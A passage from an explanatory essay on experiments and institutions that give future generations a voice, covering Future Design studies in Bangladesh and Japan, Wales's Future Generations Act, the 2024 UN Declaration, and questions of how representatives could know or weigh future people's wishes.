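Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran a similar game with 504 people in Bangladesh. In Dhaka, the capital, about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option, and having a representative made no difference. In farming villages, 31 of 42 groups chose it without a representative and 36 of 42 with one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The published version, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), also reports that adding a representative didn't work in the city.

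Shahrier and colleagues attribute the difference between Dhaka and the villages to capitalism. But villagers may also have known the people in the next group, which would give them an ordinary reason to be considerate. Discussion alone doesn't seem to make people more considerate. In a similar experiment in Nepal, city dwellers often changed their minds while deliberating, but not in ways that helped later groups.

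In a variation without a representative, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021, *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*) asked individuals to imagine themselves in the next generation before making their own choice, and more of them chose the sustainable option. This may work for the same reason as having a representative, or because people dislike ignoring what they just imagined wanting from others.

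### From the laboratory to the town hall

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, used Future Design for real planning in 2015. Some residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined they were living there in 2060. The two groups then negotiated, and many of the priorities they agreed on came from the 2060 group.

This shows that ordinary people can take on the role and influence a plan. It is harder to say how much difference the method made, because no similar town went through the same process without it. More recently, Fuchigami, Ikenaga and Kuroda (2025), in *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception*, surveyed residents of a Japanese municipality about its water supply and found that adopting the viewpoint of future people changed their opinions on how to maintain the system. The letters from the future are a reason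 not to assume that residents would also accept higher bills for it.

### Laws for future generations

The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, and to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how these bodies work and recommend changes, but can't veto a decision or fine anyone. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses to deal with the problem another way. It must also publish its response.

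In 2019, the Welsh government abandoned plans for a new stretch of motorway near Newport, which the Commissioner had opposed. Ministers cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so they might have made the same decision without the Act. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act had made a difference but wasn't driving the system-wide change intended.

Governments adopted the UN's Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 with the Pact for the Future, which also started talks on measures beyond GDP. They promised to take future generations into account, but the Declaration isn't legally binding and gives nobody the power to act on those generations' behalf. Governments plan to review it during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028, so it is too early to judge its effects. United Nations University's *Future generations* describes practical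 mechanisms for long-term governance as "underexplored".

The pool experiments give some reason to expect little from non-binding promises, since two unbound players out of five were usually enough to ruin the pool. But unlike five strangers on a website, countries deal with one another for decades and can reward or punish each other in ways the players couldn't. A duty to explain a decision in public may also restrain a minister more than it would an anonymous player.

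### Who knows what future people would want?

In all these games, the experimenters decide that later people want more money, so anyone speaking for them needs goodwill but no special insight. A real representative would have to guess what future people want. For example, one of the seven Welsh goals includes a thriving Welsh language. That may be a good aim, but present-day politicians chose it, and Welsh people in 2300 might care about it much more than we do or not at all.

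Some people may be better than others at guessing the views of future generations. United Nations University describes a Future Design workshop that the Welsh Commissioner's office held in Cardiff, and reports that older people often excel at playing people of the future. Young participants who imagined life in 2050 typically talked about new technology, such as flying cars. But the organisers can only judge whether a performance is thoughtful, because nobody can compare it with the views of people in 2050.

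We also can't use the games to learn which objective is right, because keeping the pool full is the best choice under all the main ones. It increases the total number of units, the average per person and the amount that the worst-off group gets. Suppose a group instead had to choose between leaving 10 units each to 100 people and leaving 5 units each to 300 people. The first option has the higher average and the second has the higher total, 1,500 units against 1,000. The group could still vote, but the experimenters couldn't score the result as a success or a failure without choosing an objective themselves. And a representative of future people would have to decide whether she also speaks for the additional 200 who will exist only if the group chooses the second option.

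It is also unclear how much weight such representatives should have. The students in Kochi gave the future one voice out of three. If everyone who will ever live had an equal vote, and humanity had 10¹⁴ descendants, as in the Earth-bound estimate, the 8 billion people alive today would have about 0.008% of the votes. Living people would have to cast the rest, and experiments with proxy votes suggest that we can't fully trust them to use those votes for future generations. When Japanese researchers gave some participants extra votes for this purpose, some of them used the votes to benefit themselves. In another experiment, parents could propose one donation for themselves and another on behalf of their children, and the resulting donation was smaller than when each parent had a single vote.
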